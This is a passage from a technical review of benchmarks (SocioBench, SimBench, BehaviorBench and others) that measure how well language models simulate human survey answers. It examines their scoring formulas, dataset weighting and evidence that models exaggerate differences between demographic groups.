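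The same problem affects comparisons between domains. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose the most popular answer to one five-option question, and 25 per cent do so on another. Random guessing scores 20 per cent on both, but a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 60 per cent on the first and 25 per cent on the second. Religion may have the highest scores because models simulate religious people well or because more of its questions have one dominant answer, and the published scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

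### Scarce training text and other explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between domains to training data, arguing that models understand questions less well on subjects they have seen too little text about. They did not measure how much text on each subject the models had seen, and they offer no other test of the idea. The explanation also does not obviously fit the results, because health is a common subject in books and on the internet, yet it is among the weakest domains.

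Citizenship and national identity are so closely related that the programme combined them in a single survey in 2023, as ISSP's *Modules by year* shows. Yet in SocioBench, GPT-4o does eight points better on citizenship than on national identity, and five points better after subtracting chance. Something other than the broad topic must account for much of that gap.

One possible explanation is the survey year, which ranges from 2012 for family to 2021 for health. The published prompt does not include the year, although a model could work it out from the respondent's age and year of birth. A model that answers as people would today may be wrong about what they thought in 2012. The ISSP has now released its 2022 family survey, with answers from 32 countries.

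Wang and colleagues partly tested the effect of the year by running Llama-3.3-70B on an earlier survey for seven of the domains. They found no consistent trend. Accuracy on work fell from 43.70 per cent for the 2005 survey to 38.80 for 2015, while accuracy on religion rose from 39.31 for 2008 to 41.26 for 2018. They concluded that the domain matters more than the survey round, but their figures only modestly support this. The two surveys of the same domain differed by 2.1 points on average, while two different domains differed by 2.4 points in the later surveys and 3.1 in the earlier ones. Without guessing rates for the earlier surveys, it is impossible to tell whether the drop in accuracy on work came from people's answers or from longer scales.

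The number and mix of countries also differ between domains, from 25 countries for social inequality to 39 for family, and models do worse on some regions. On religion, GPT-4o was right 42.5 per cent of the time for Europeans and 34.4 per cent for Africans. Replacing a tenth of the Europeans with Africans would lower the average by only 0.8 points, so a domain would need a very different mix for this to matter much. Among European respondents alone, GPT-4o's five best domains rank in the same order as in the full sample, and health is still last. Regional mix is therefore unlikely to explain the raw ranking, though the particular European countries may differ between domains.

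A stricter comparison would use the same countries throughout. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) does this with four ISSP surveys from 2020 to 2023, on the environment, health, gender and identity, keeping only the 20 countries that took part in all four. These surveys also span three years instead of nine.

Another possible explanation is that the persona contains more relevant information for some domains than for others. The prompt includes whether the respondent voted in the last election, and one citizenship question asks how important it is for a good citizen always to vote. The prompt also includes religious affiliation and attendance at services, which should help with questions about religion, whereas the published example contains nothing about the respondent's health. This cannot fully explain the differences, because the prompt has many details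 about jobs and working hours, yet work ranks only seventh after the correction for chance.

To measure how useful such details are, a separate team took 76 attributes from SocioBench's religion data and calculated how much each one alone reduced the uncertainty about a person's religious stance (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*). The most informative fifth of the attributes accounted for about half of the total reduction, and the typical attribute removed only 1.4 per cent of the uncertainty. One or two well-chosen details could therefore raise a domain's score more than dozens of others. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) likewise reports, from eleven datasets, that only some of the things surveys measure have a detectable link to demographic profiles. SocioBench does not include a demographic lookup,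 which would show how predictable each domain is from the details in the prompt.

The 2026 religion test also gives a reason not to treat the accuracy ranking as a ranking of group-level fidelity. When the researchers increased the share of attributes in the prompt from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent, the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, a large model, rose by a relative 3 per cent or so, but its total variation distance from the real answers grew by 20 per cent. Across all their tasks, accuracy and group-level fidelity moved in opposite directions in about a quarter of such increases.

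SocioBench has no human ceiling either, because it holds only one set of answers from each person and so provides no measure of how often people repeat their own answers. People who answer the same question twice do not always choose the same option, and they are probably less consistent on a seven-point scale than on a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o's 35 per cent on the health questions would be a respectable result if people repeated their own answers only half of the time, but a poor one if they did so nine times out of ten. Exact matching also gives no credit for near misses. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the persona-prompted models were off by about a quarter of the scale on average, or roughly one step on a five-point question.

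## Twenty datasets on one scale, from opinions to moral dilemmas and jokes

SocioBench's ten domains all come from one survey programme, so they share a style of question and similar ways of recruiting people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines that programme with nineteen other datasets, including personality tests, gambles, dilemmas about driverless cars and ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues wanted a single score that would work for all twenty, because most earlier studies had tested a few models on one task with their own measure. They presented the benchmark in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

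### Which datasets got in

Hu and colleagues searched large archives of social-science data and tracked down the data behind well-known papers. They required each dataset to have many participants, a licence that allows redistribution, questions that make sense on their own, a fixed set or scale of answers, and wording in English or a validated translation. They favoured datasets that nobody had yet used to test simulation, but included OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA to allow comparison with earlier work.

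Of the 19 rejected datasets that the paper lists as examples, 12 were excluded because of their licences, including the General Social Survey, the Demographic and Health Surveys and the film-rating collection MovieLens. The mix of domains in SimBench therefore depends partly on licensing. Health appears mainly through one of the ISSP surveys, and the closest dataset to consumer taste is the collection of jokes.

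Hu and colleagues rejected the other seven for practical reasons. Project Implicit measures reaction times, which are hard to simulate with a language model, and the World Risk Poll did not provide its raw question wording. MobLab, a collection of online economic games, had too few questions and little demographic detail.

### Four kinds of task in one format

Hu and colleagues had to make every question multiple choice. People had rated the jokes on a continuous scale from −10 to 10, which the researchers divided into five bands. They also split a general knowledge test of 32 questions, each with ten possible answers, into 320 yes-or-no questions. All the questions are in English, even those from surveys conducted in other languages, so that weak foreign-language skills would not count against a model.

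The questions fall into four kinds. Some ask for a decision, such as which of two gambling machines to play, or whether a car with failed brakes should hit pedestrians or a barrier that will kill its passengers. Self-assessment questions ask whether a statement such as "I am always prepared" describes the respondent. Judgement questions ask about something other than the respondent, such as how funny a joke is or whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe. Problem-solving questions have a correct answer, but a faithful simulation has to get them wrong as often as people do.

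Each test case in SimBench pairs one question with one population, and the model estimates how that population answered. In the general half of SimBench, the prompt describes a dataset's broad population, as in "You are an Amazon Mechanical Turk worker from the United States" (Mechanical Turk is a website that pays people for small online tasks). In the group half, the prompt adds one characteristic, such as an age group or a religion.

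| Dataset | What people answered | Average answers per question | Cases, general half | Cases, group half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Pew polls of Americans | 5,339 | 500 | 984 |
| European Social Survey | Attitudes in Europe | 41,540 | 500 | 1,643 |
| Afrobarometer | Attitudes in Africa | 52,900 | 500 | 1,531 |
| ISSP | Five surveys, 2017 to 2021 | 7,074 | 500 | 940 |
| Latinobarómetro | Attitudes in Latin America | 18,083 | 500 | 1,245 |
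| GlobalOpinionQA | Opinion in many countries | unknown | 500 | none |
| TISP | Trust in science | 69,234 | 485 | none |
| Choices13k | Choices between two gambles | 17 | 500 | none |
| Moral Machine | Driverless-car dilemmas | 4,601 | 500 | none |
| Moral Machine Classic | Runaway-trolley dilemmas | 17,720 | 15 | none |
| ChaosNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 500 | none |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot replies | 72 | 500 | none |
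| Number Game | Whether a number fits a sequence | 10 | 500 | none |
| OSPsychMGKT | General knowledge | 18,644 | 500 | none |
| Wisdom of Crowds | Factual questions | 518 | 114 | none |
| OSPsychBig5 | Big Five personality test | 19,632 | 250 | none |
| OSPsychMACH | Machiavellianism test | 54,974 | 100 | none |
| OSPsychRWAS | Right-wing authoritarianism scale | 6,918 | 22 | none |
| ConspiracyCorr | Belief in conspiracy theories | 26,416 | 45 | none |
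| Jester | How funny jokes are | 779 | 136 | none |

Some of the smaller datasets contain fewer distinct questions than these counts suggest. ConspiracyCorr has nine questions but 45 cases, and the Machiavellianism test has 20 questions but 100 cases. The paper describes one case per question, which doesn't explain why these datasets have five times as many cases as questions. Its breakdown of the general half by country suggests that some questions are repeated for several countries.

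### The score

Raw total variation distance would be a poor common scale because it depends on the format of the questions. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on several surveys and gave it one demographic detail about each group. The distance between its answers and the human ones was 0.151 on the General Social Survey, where questions had an average of 3.1 options, and 0.204 and 0.323 on two sets of experiments, where they had an average of seven. They attribute the difference partly to the number of options.

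SimBench therefore compares the model's distance with that of equal shares:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the human answer distribution, $Q$ is the model's, and $U$ gives every answer an equal share. A perfect match scores 100, a model as far off as $U$ scores 0, and a model further off scores below 0. In the earlier example of a group that split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the model missed by 0.20 and $U$ by 0.167, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.167), or about −20.

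This formula breaks down when people are almost evenly divided. If 51 per cent of people say yes and the model predicts 55, the model is off by only 0.04, but equal shares are off by 0.01, and the score is −300. If people split exactly in half, the formula divides by zero. The published score avoids this by dividing by the average distance of equal shares over the whole dataset $D$:

$$S_i=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P_i,Q_i)}{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D}\mathrm{TV}(P_j,U_j)}\right)$$

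With a dataset average of 0.30, the model that predicted 55 per cent would score 87. A single question's score now depends on the other questions in its dataset. The distance of 0.20 that gave −20 would give 50 in a dataset where the mean distance of equal shares is 0.40. But the average score over a whole dataset is easy to interpret, because it equals 100 times one minus the ratio of the model's mean distance to the mean distance of equal shares.

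Hu and colleagues assigned a score of zero to guessing equal shares for every answer, because that guess requires no knowledge of the population. A positive score therefore does not show that a model does better than a demographic lookup or last year's survey.

### What the models scored

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 34.55 and the open model DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.52. Thirty-four models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Claude's raw error was 0.197 on the general half and 0.183 on the group half, compared with 0.335 and 0.362 for a guess of equal shares.

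The leading models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and the respondents themselves. On OpinionQA, the best scores were around 60. Scores were lower for the gambles and the driverless-car dilemmas. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a gap between simulating what people value and simulating what they do. They can't test this directly with their data, because different people answered the attitude questions and the dilemmas.

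For the gambles there is also a statistical explanation. Only about 17 people chose between each pair, so the human reference is noisy. If people typically split 75 to 25, the formula for sampling noise in the book ratings implies that a model that predicted the true probabilities would still miss by about 0.08. Predicting equal shares would miss by roughly 0.25, so even that perfect model would score only about 66. SimBench reports no human ceiling for any dataset, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score is due to the model. Sampling noise is not a problem for the driverless-car dilemmas, since thousands of people answered each one.

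Despite the low score on the gambles, Hu and colleagues estimated that the models' predictions were about as close to the human answers there as on American opinion. They ran a regression on the raw distances that held constant the model and how divided the human answers were. Compared with Afrobarometer, distances were 0.10 smaller on the gambles and 0.11 smaller on OpinionQA. The gambles probably scored low because equal shares are a much better guess for a choice between two gambles than for a poll question.

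The worst results were on Machiavellianism, conspiracy beliefs and jokes, where even the best models often did worse than predicting equal shares. Hu and colleagues suspect that developers' safety training makes models less likely to express cynical or false beliefs. That is plausible, but GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on the authoritarianism scale, which also covers views that such training would probably discourage. The low scores on jokes may have a simpler explanation. The prompt identifies the raters only as users of a joke website, and their demographics are unknown, so a model has little information about whose sense of humour to predict. The same regression shows that the jokes also had the largest raw distances, 0.11 above Afrobarometer, so the formula alone does not explain their low scores.

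### How the mix of questions sets the headline

The overall score is an average over test cases, so datasets with more cases count for more. In the general half, Hu and colleagues cap each dataset at 500 cases, which keeps the largest from dominating, but each of the twelve datasets at the cap still has 33 times the weight of the three trolley dilemmas.

The group half changes the balance much more. It uses only five large opinion surveys, because the other datasets have too few people in each group for reliable figures. Those five surveys also supply 2,500 of the 7,167 general cases, so they make up about two-thirds of the headline score, whether one pools all the cases or weights the two halves equally. Adding GlobalOpinionQA and the survey on trust in science brings the share to nearly three-quarters.

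By contrast, the Machiavellianism, conspiracy and joke datasets together account for about 2 per cent of the overall score, so a model could improve by 50 points on each and gain only about one point overall.

Such choices matter a lot. Suppose a model scores 60 on a 500-question opinion survey and −40 on a 100-question joke collection.

- If the two datasets count equally, the model scores 10.
- If every question counts equally, it scores 43.
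- If the benchmark adds a second half with 500 more opinion questions, on which the model again scores 60, the total rises to 51.

The model's answers to the original questions are the same under each weighting, and none of these weightings is correct in general. A polling company might reasonably want opinion questions to dominate, while a psychologist planning to simulate gambling experiments would do better to use the score for gambles than the total. But 40.80 is mostly a score for simulating opinion surveys, even though most of the twenty datasets are not opinion surveys.

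### Agreement, disagreement and instruction tuning

Models also differ in how well they handle consensus and disagreement. Hu and colleagues measure disagreement by the normalised entropy of the human answers:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the share of people choosing option $i$. The value is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people are spread evenly over the options. A yes-or-no question that splits people 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.47.

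They compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the questions by entropy, a measure of how much people's answers varied, and calculated how many points the tuned version gained over the base model at each level. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by as much as 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of 76 to 24. At higher entropy, the tuned models simulated people's answers worse than the base models did.

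The correlation between entropy and the gain was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, which smooth out most of the variation. Entropy predicts the result for any single question much less reliably. The regression on individual questions explained only 17 per cent of the variation in distance, even with the model and dataset included as predictors.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by what the two stages of training reward. Both stages can be described with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how one distribution differs from another:

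$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In the first stage, $p$ is the text that people wrote and $q$ is the model. The sum becomes very large if people often write something the model gives almost no probability, so the model learns to give every common answer some probability. Later training with rewards swaps $p$ and $q$, so the model's own probabilities weight the sum. A reasonable answer that the model has stopped giving then adds nothing to the sum, so the model can settle on one highly rated answer and drop the rest.

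However, the comparison does not isolate this effect, because the models in each pair differ in elicitation method as well as training. Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state a distribution, because tuned models did much worse with token probabilities. The theory is also about which answers a model produces, but the tuned models were stating percentages for a whole population.

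Poor base models could produce much of the same pattern. No base model scored above 16, so on average they were not much better than equal shares, which are bound to do well when people disagree. If a more accurate model missed by 0.15 on every yes-or-no question, its error would be 0.15 larger than that of equal shares where people split evenly. Where people split 95 to 5, equal shares would miss by 0.45, so the model's error would be 0.30 smaller. Replacing a weak predictor with a more accurate one would therefore help on consensus questions and hurt on divided ones, even if training had not changed the model's range of answers.

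A further analysis by Hu and colleagues provides some more direct evidence that tuning narrows the range of answers. After controlling for the human answers, the dataset and the model family, they found that the tuned models' distributions had an entropy about 0.11 lower than the base models'. They estimate that this narrowing lowered the score by 1.74 points, while other effects of tuning, probably including better understanding of the prompt, raised it by 6.46, for a net gain of 4.72 points. This split assumes that the controls captured everything else that matters, and the difference in elicitation method remains.

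Later work on experiments found a similar pattern. *Chiron*, a model described in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), simulated the participants of 15 social-science studies and had an error of 0.0755 in its answer distributions, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for leading general models. According to the paper, instruction tuning makes simulated participants too alike. This exaggerates standardised effects, which are calculated by dividing the difference between two conditions by the spread within them. If the simulated spread is half the real one and the difference is the same, the effect looks twice as large.

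### Religious groups and other groups

For the half that covers demographic groups, Hu and colleagues picked the questions on which those groups differ most. They compared each model's score for a group with its score for the general population on the same question. All five leading models scored lower on the groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average.

The largest drop, 9.9 points, came when the prompt described how religious people were or how often they practised. The drop was 5.0 points for political leaning, 4.8 for religion, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. Giving every answer an equal share misses by about 0.36 in this half, so a 9.9-point drop adds roughly 0.035 to the distance, which puts another three to four people in every hundred on the wrong answer.

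In SocioBench, by contrast, religion was among the best domains. The two results are compatible, because SocioBench's is about questions on religion, while SimBench's is about religious and non-religious people answering questions on any subject. A model may correctly predict that regular churchgoers believe in God and still exaggerate how much they differ from others on taxes or the environment. Hu and colleagues regard the drops as an upper limit, because groups differ more on the questions selected for SimBench than on most questions.

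### Size, reasoning and newer models

Larger models did better. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion, a gain of roughly five points for each doubling in size. Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could reason before answering, and OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning leads models to predict overly rational answers, though they tested only four models this way.

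In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) studied size more carefully by comparing 85 models that shared one design and one collection of web text but were trained with different amounts of computing. More computing reliably improved predictions of opinions and of behaviour in psychology experiments, but not of human risk aversion. Predictions of risk aversion did not improve between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters even after the models were trained on the task. If this continues, larger models will get higher overall SimBench scores by predicting its opinion surveys better, without getting much better at predicting choices in its gambles.

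The published SimBench ranking stops with models from spring 2025. Lee and colleagues, who adopted its baselines in October 2026, still used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have much lower raw distances on some other opinion questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports 0.062 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.061 for Opus 5.5, with worked examples in the prompt. These figures can't be converted into SimBench scores. The task also seems easier, since a simple national figure was off by only 0.056 on a set of held-out questions in the same study.

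### BehaviorBench: 2026 models and a human ceiling

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models, including several from 2026, on twelve tasks. Much of its data comes from the MobLab games that SimBench left out. It also uses the Big Five test, apparently with the same 19,719 respondents as SimBench. Some of its other tasks, such as economics contest problems, test a model's own knowledge instead of its ability to simulate people.

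Most tasks have both an individual-level and a group-level score, and the models' rankings on the two differ considerably. Claude Opus 5 came first at predicting individuals and third at predicting groups, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from fourth for individuals to eleventh for groups. Centaur, a Llama model with extra training on psychology experiments, rose from eighteenth to second. Part of the reason is that the leading general models' answers varied too little, with only 53 to 70 per cent of the human standard deviation, compared with 93 per cent for Centaur.

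BehaviorBench also provides a ceiling on model performance, which SimBench lacks. Huang and colleagues drew new samples from the human answers, each as large as the original, and measured how far these were from the original distribution. On average across the tasks, the best model's Wasserstein distance was 4.6 times this sampling error. Resampling accounts for variation in who happened to take part, but not for whether the same people would answer differently another day.

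That figure comes from predicting one person at a time and adding up the answers. When the models stated the distribution directly, the gap was much smaller. On personality questions, with a ceiling of 0.26, Opus 5's distance fell from 0.73 to 0.36 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.88 to 0.39. But Centaur's rose from 0.43 to 0.78, so changing the method moved it from the closest of the three to the farthest.

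GPT-4.1 was tested on both benchmarks, so it gives a rough measure of progress since SimBench. Its stated distributions were off by 0.40 on the personality questions. Opus 5 improved on that only slightly, though GPT-4.1's error was already close to the ceiling. In the first round of the economic games, on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1 was off by 9.7, Opus 5 by 8.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5.4, with a ceiling of 2.0.

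## Two large surveys under one protocol: American attitudes and world values

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares its models with a demographic lookup on two surveys, keeping the models, prompts and scoring the same for both. Neither SimBench nor SocioBench includes a comparison with a demographic lookup.

The first is the General Social Survey, an academic survey of Americans whose data go back to 1972. Chen and colleagues took ten of its questions from the 2016 to 2024 surveys. Three ask whether other people are trustworthy, fair and helpful, and the rest cover happiness, gender roles, confidence in banks, the death penalty, marijuana, abortion and gun permits. The second is the World Values Survey, from which they took 16 questions and the answers of 91,774 people in 63 countries. The topics include corruption, immigration, the importance of God and whether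 dodging a fare on public transport is ever justifiable.

The American persona prompt lists age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. The world values prompt lists age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lives in an urban or rural area, but nothing about politics or religion.

Chen and colleagues tested two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. All four are behind the current generation. Each model simulated about 100 respondents per question under each of two prompt formats, giving a single answer in one and a probability for every option in the other.

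### Four floors, fitted on other people

The simplest floor is the most common answer to each question, which ignores the persona altogether.

The second is a demographic lookup. For an American respondent, it finds people with the same degree, race, sex and political views and returns their most common answer. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it matches on degree and race only. If that group is also too small, it returns the most common answer overall. For the World Values Survey, it matches on country, education and age group, then on country alone.

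The third, logistic regression, estimates from real answers how much each characteristic raises or lowers the probability of each option. It adds up these effects for each person and converts the totals into probabilities. It can therefore use all the details in the prompt without needing 20 people who share every one of them. The fourth, a random forest, averages 300 decision trees, each of which sorts people through successive splits, such as by degree and then by age. It can pick up combinations that the regression misses, for instance if education makes a difference only among conservatives.

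Chen and colleagues fitted the floors on half of the respondents and scored them on the other half. If they had used the same people for both, the lookup table would already contain the answers it had to predict. In a group of 20 evenly divided between two answers, one person's answer could decide which counts as the most common, making the lookup table seem more accurate than it is. A random forest is even more prone to this, because its trees can keep splitting until they nearly reproduce individual people's answers.

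The floors still have a large advantage over the models because they learn from roughly 4,300 real answers to each American question and 45,000 to each world-values question, while the models see none. The lookup is therefore a reasonable test for a researcher who already has survey data, but it can't be built for a question that has never been asked. Another kind of floor predicts answers using the similarity in meaning between questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found that models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did not always beat it.

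### Predicting individual answers

| Exact matches (%) | American questions | World values |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 58.9 | 38.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single answer | 56.3 | 23.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, distribution | 58.9 | 27.7 |
| Haiku 4.5, single answer | 58.7 | 17.0 |
| Haiku 4.5, distribution | 58.3 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, single answer | 56.9 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distribution | 58.2 | 26.7 |
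| Llama 3.1 8B, single answer | 49.6 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distribution | 50.9 | 18.2 |

On the American questions, the best language models only tied with the lookup. Logistic regression reached 62.2 per cent, about three points above the best language model, and the random forest reached 58.3 per cent. The regression is a fairer comparison than the lookup because it uses all seven details in the persona prompt, while the lookup uses at most four. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) similarly reports that statistical models predicted individuals better than language models given the same information.

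On world values, every model scored 11 to 22 points below the lookup. Longer scales make exact matches rarer for the models and the lookup alike, so they don't explain the gap. Haiku's single answers were barely better than random guessing, which would be right about 15 per cent of the time on these questions.

Exact matching makes the shortfall look larger than it is, because 11 of the 16 world-values questions have ten-point scales and near misses on them get no credit. On average, Llama 3.3 70B's answer was 1.83 scale points away from the person's, and the lookup's was 1.74 away. The lookup could have come closer by returning each group's median answer, which minimises the average distance, instead of its most common answer.

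Chen and colleagues also scored the probability that each model gave to the person's actual answer. On world values, Sonnet's log-loss, the average negative logarithm of that probability, was 1.88, compared with 1.85 for the lookup. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 15.3 and 15.7 per cent, which is close to a tie. The lookup had a clearer lead on the Brier score, which adds up squared errors over all the options, with 0.74 against Sonnet's 0.81 (lower is better). Its lead may be smaller on log-loss because that score heavily penalises a predictor for giving almost no probability to an answer that someone then chooses, and a lookup group of 20 people will often leave some of the ten options empty.

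So the lookup beat the models on world values under every scoring rule, but by how much depends heavily on the rule.

Some of the distribution results are also less reliable than they appear, because the table leaves out replies that the scoring program could not read. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable distribution 57 per cent of the time on the American questions and 85 per cent of the time on world values. Haiku failed 40 per cent of the time on world values, and its score there falls from 26.9 per cent to 16 per cent if each failure counts as a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues limited replies to 100 tokens, and a list of ten probabilities takes up most of that, so the limit may have cut some replies off.

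### Matching the whole group

The models did much better at the group level when they stated a distribution than when they gave single answers. Chen and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Durmus and colleagues used for GlobalOpinionQA. Like total variation distance, it runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. On the American questions, stated distributions scored 0.011 to 0.023 and single answers 0.056 to 0.090. On world values, the two models with no unusable replies scored 0.037 and 0.046 for stated distributions, and all four models scored between 0.23 and 0.38 for single answers.

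Chen and colleagues describe the American result as essentially the human distribution, which is generous. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the divergence is about 0.011 when a model predicts 62 per cent yes and 0.037 when it predicts 72 per cent. Errors of 12 and 22 points would be serious in an opinion poll. Chen and colleagues also don't compare the group-level scores with a floor. The half of the respondents they used for fitting would almost certainly have matched the other half far more closely than any model did.

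A model can match groups reasonably well and individuals badly if it answers as a typical member of each group would. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found this pattern in the European Social Survey. They gave two models 31 details, including 21 personal values, about each of 14,000 respondents and asked 15 attitude questions. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answer expected for someone with that profile, while the respondents' own answers correlated at only 0.44. But the models' answers correlated at less than 0.3 with those of the particular people they were simulating.

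### How much group membership explains

If a model gives everyone in a group the typical answer, the group will seem to determine people's opinions more than it really does. Chen and colleagues measured this with eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership accounts for:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups}+\text{variance within groups}}$$

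It is 0 when knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 1 when everyone within a group gives the same answer but answers differ between groups.

Suppose two equally large groups of real people answer on a scale from 1 to 3, with averages of 1.9 and 2.1. Each average is 0.1 from the overall mean of 2, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. If the variance within each group is 0.6, eta squared is 0.01/0.61, or 0.016. Now suppose a model simulates the same groups, with averages of 1.3 and 2.7 and a variance of 0.2 within each. The variance between groups is 0.7² = 0.49, and eta squared is 0.49/0.69, or 0.71. Group membership explains less than 2 per cent of the variation among the real people and 71 per cent among the simulated ones.

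Chen and colleagues found differences of that size. Political views accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10 per cent among real people and 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested 18 models and also found that they relied heavily on partisanship when simulating Americans' opinions on policy. The pattern held for every issue.

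Those two questions are extreme cases. The median difference between a model's eta squared and the human value was between 0.03 and 0.10 on the American questions, and between 0.03 and 0.14 on world values (leaving out the results with many unusable replies). The American figures come from only three questions, about happiness, gender roles and banks, because eta squared needs answers with a natural order.

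Eta squared can rise without any change in the gap between groups. If the averages in the example stayed at 1.9 and 2.1 but almost everyone answered 2, the variance within each group could fall to 0.09. Eta squared would then be 0.10, six times the human figure, even though the model had the group averages right. If a model gives every respondent the same answer, there is no variation to explain, so eta squared is undefined. That may be why some models have results for only eight of the twelve American combinations of question and grouping. If so, the measure leaves out the cases where a model showed no group differences at all.

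### What a hundred respondents can show

For real people, Chen and colleagues calculated eta squared from the full data, but for the models they used only about 100 respondents per question. This inflates the difference, because small groups differ by chance. If answers had nothing to do with group membership, eta squared in a sample of $n$ people from $k$ groups would still average

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

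With 100 people in seven political categories, the bias is 6/99, or about 0.06, which is as large as most of the median differences on the American questions. Groupings with fewer categories, such as sex, produce a smaller bias. The bias could be much larger when the groups are countries. The World Values Survey sample has about 91 respondents per question, and if they came from all 63 countries, random answers would average 0.69. Chen and colleagues drew repeated samples from the same respondents to get confidence intervals, but this does not remove the bias. Their second measure, Cramér's V, treats answers as unordered categories and so covers all the questions, but it also rises in small samples.

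The most extreme results hold up despite this objection. A sample of 100 real people would typically give an eta squared of about 0.07 for politics and confidence in banks, far below 0.67. The typical result is much less secure. Scoring a random sample of 100 real people per question in the same way as the models would have shown whether it holds up too.

Suchecki and Florès provide better evidence on that point because they compared real and simulated answers for the same 14,000 people. They used a regression to predict each answer from the persona and tested it on people left out of the fitting, which avoids the small-sample bias. The persona accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in people's answers, 70 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's.

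Suchecki and Florès then tested whether the models' higher explained share reflected real exaggeration or only a loss of variety. GPT-5-mini's answers had only 62 per cent of the human variance, and a smaller total variance automatically raises the share explained. When they divided the explained variation by the human variance instead, the result was 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini, still more than twice the human 0.19. Differences between personas therefore had a larger effect on the models' answers than the same differences have on people's.

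### Choosing the wrong group

Companies often use surveys to find out which group holds an opinion most strongly, so Chen and colleagues tested how misleading the models' answers would be for this purpose. For each question and grouping, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest shares.

With single answers, Sonnet's median gap between those groups was 2.3 times the human gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on world values. It picked the wrong group as the highest in 50 per cent of the American cases and 72 per cent of the world-values cases. In 28 per cent of the world-values cases, the real groups differed by no more than 10 points but the simulated groups differed by at least 25. For Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was as high as 41 per cent.

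Small samples are a serious problem here too. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges from 13 to 24 per cent across the seven political categories, a gap of 11 points. If a pollster asked 100 people, each category would contain about 14. By a rough calculation, the highest and lowest categories would then differ by about 28 points on average, even if politics made no difference. The pollster would also often pick the wrong category as the most confident. Sonnet's typical exaggeration is therefore hard to distinguish from that of a very small poll of real people.

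Some discrepancies are too large to explain that way. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real education groups differed by less than 5 points, while the simulated ones differed by 74. A company relying on the simulation would wrongly conclude that opinion on this question varies sharply with education.

### A study that found the opposite

Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center likewise report, in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. But Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that models make groups look too similar. They tested eleven open models on a Pew survey about economic inequality and an ISSP survey about national identity. In the median model, differences between groups were about a fifth of their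 real size. Black Americans were 20 points less likely than white Americans to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, yet seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

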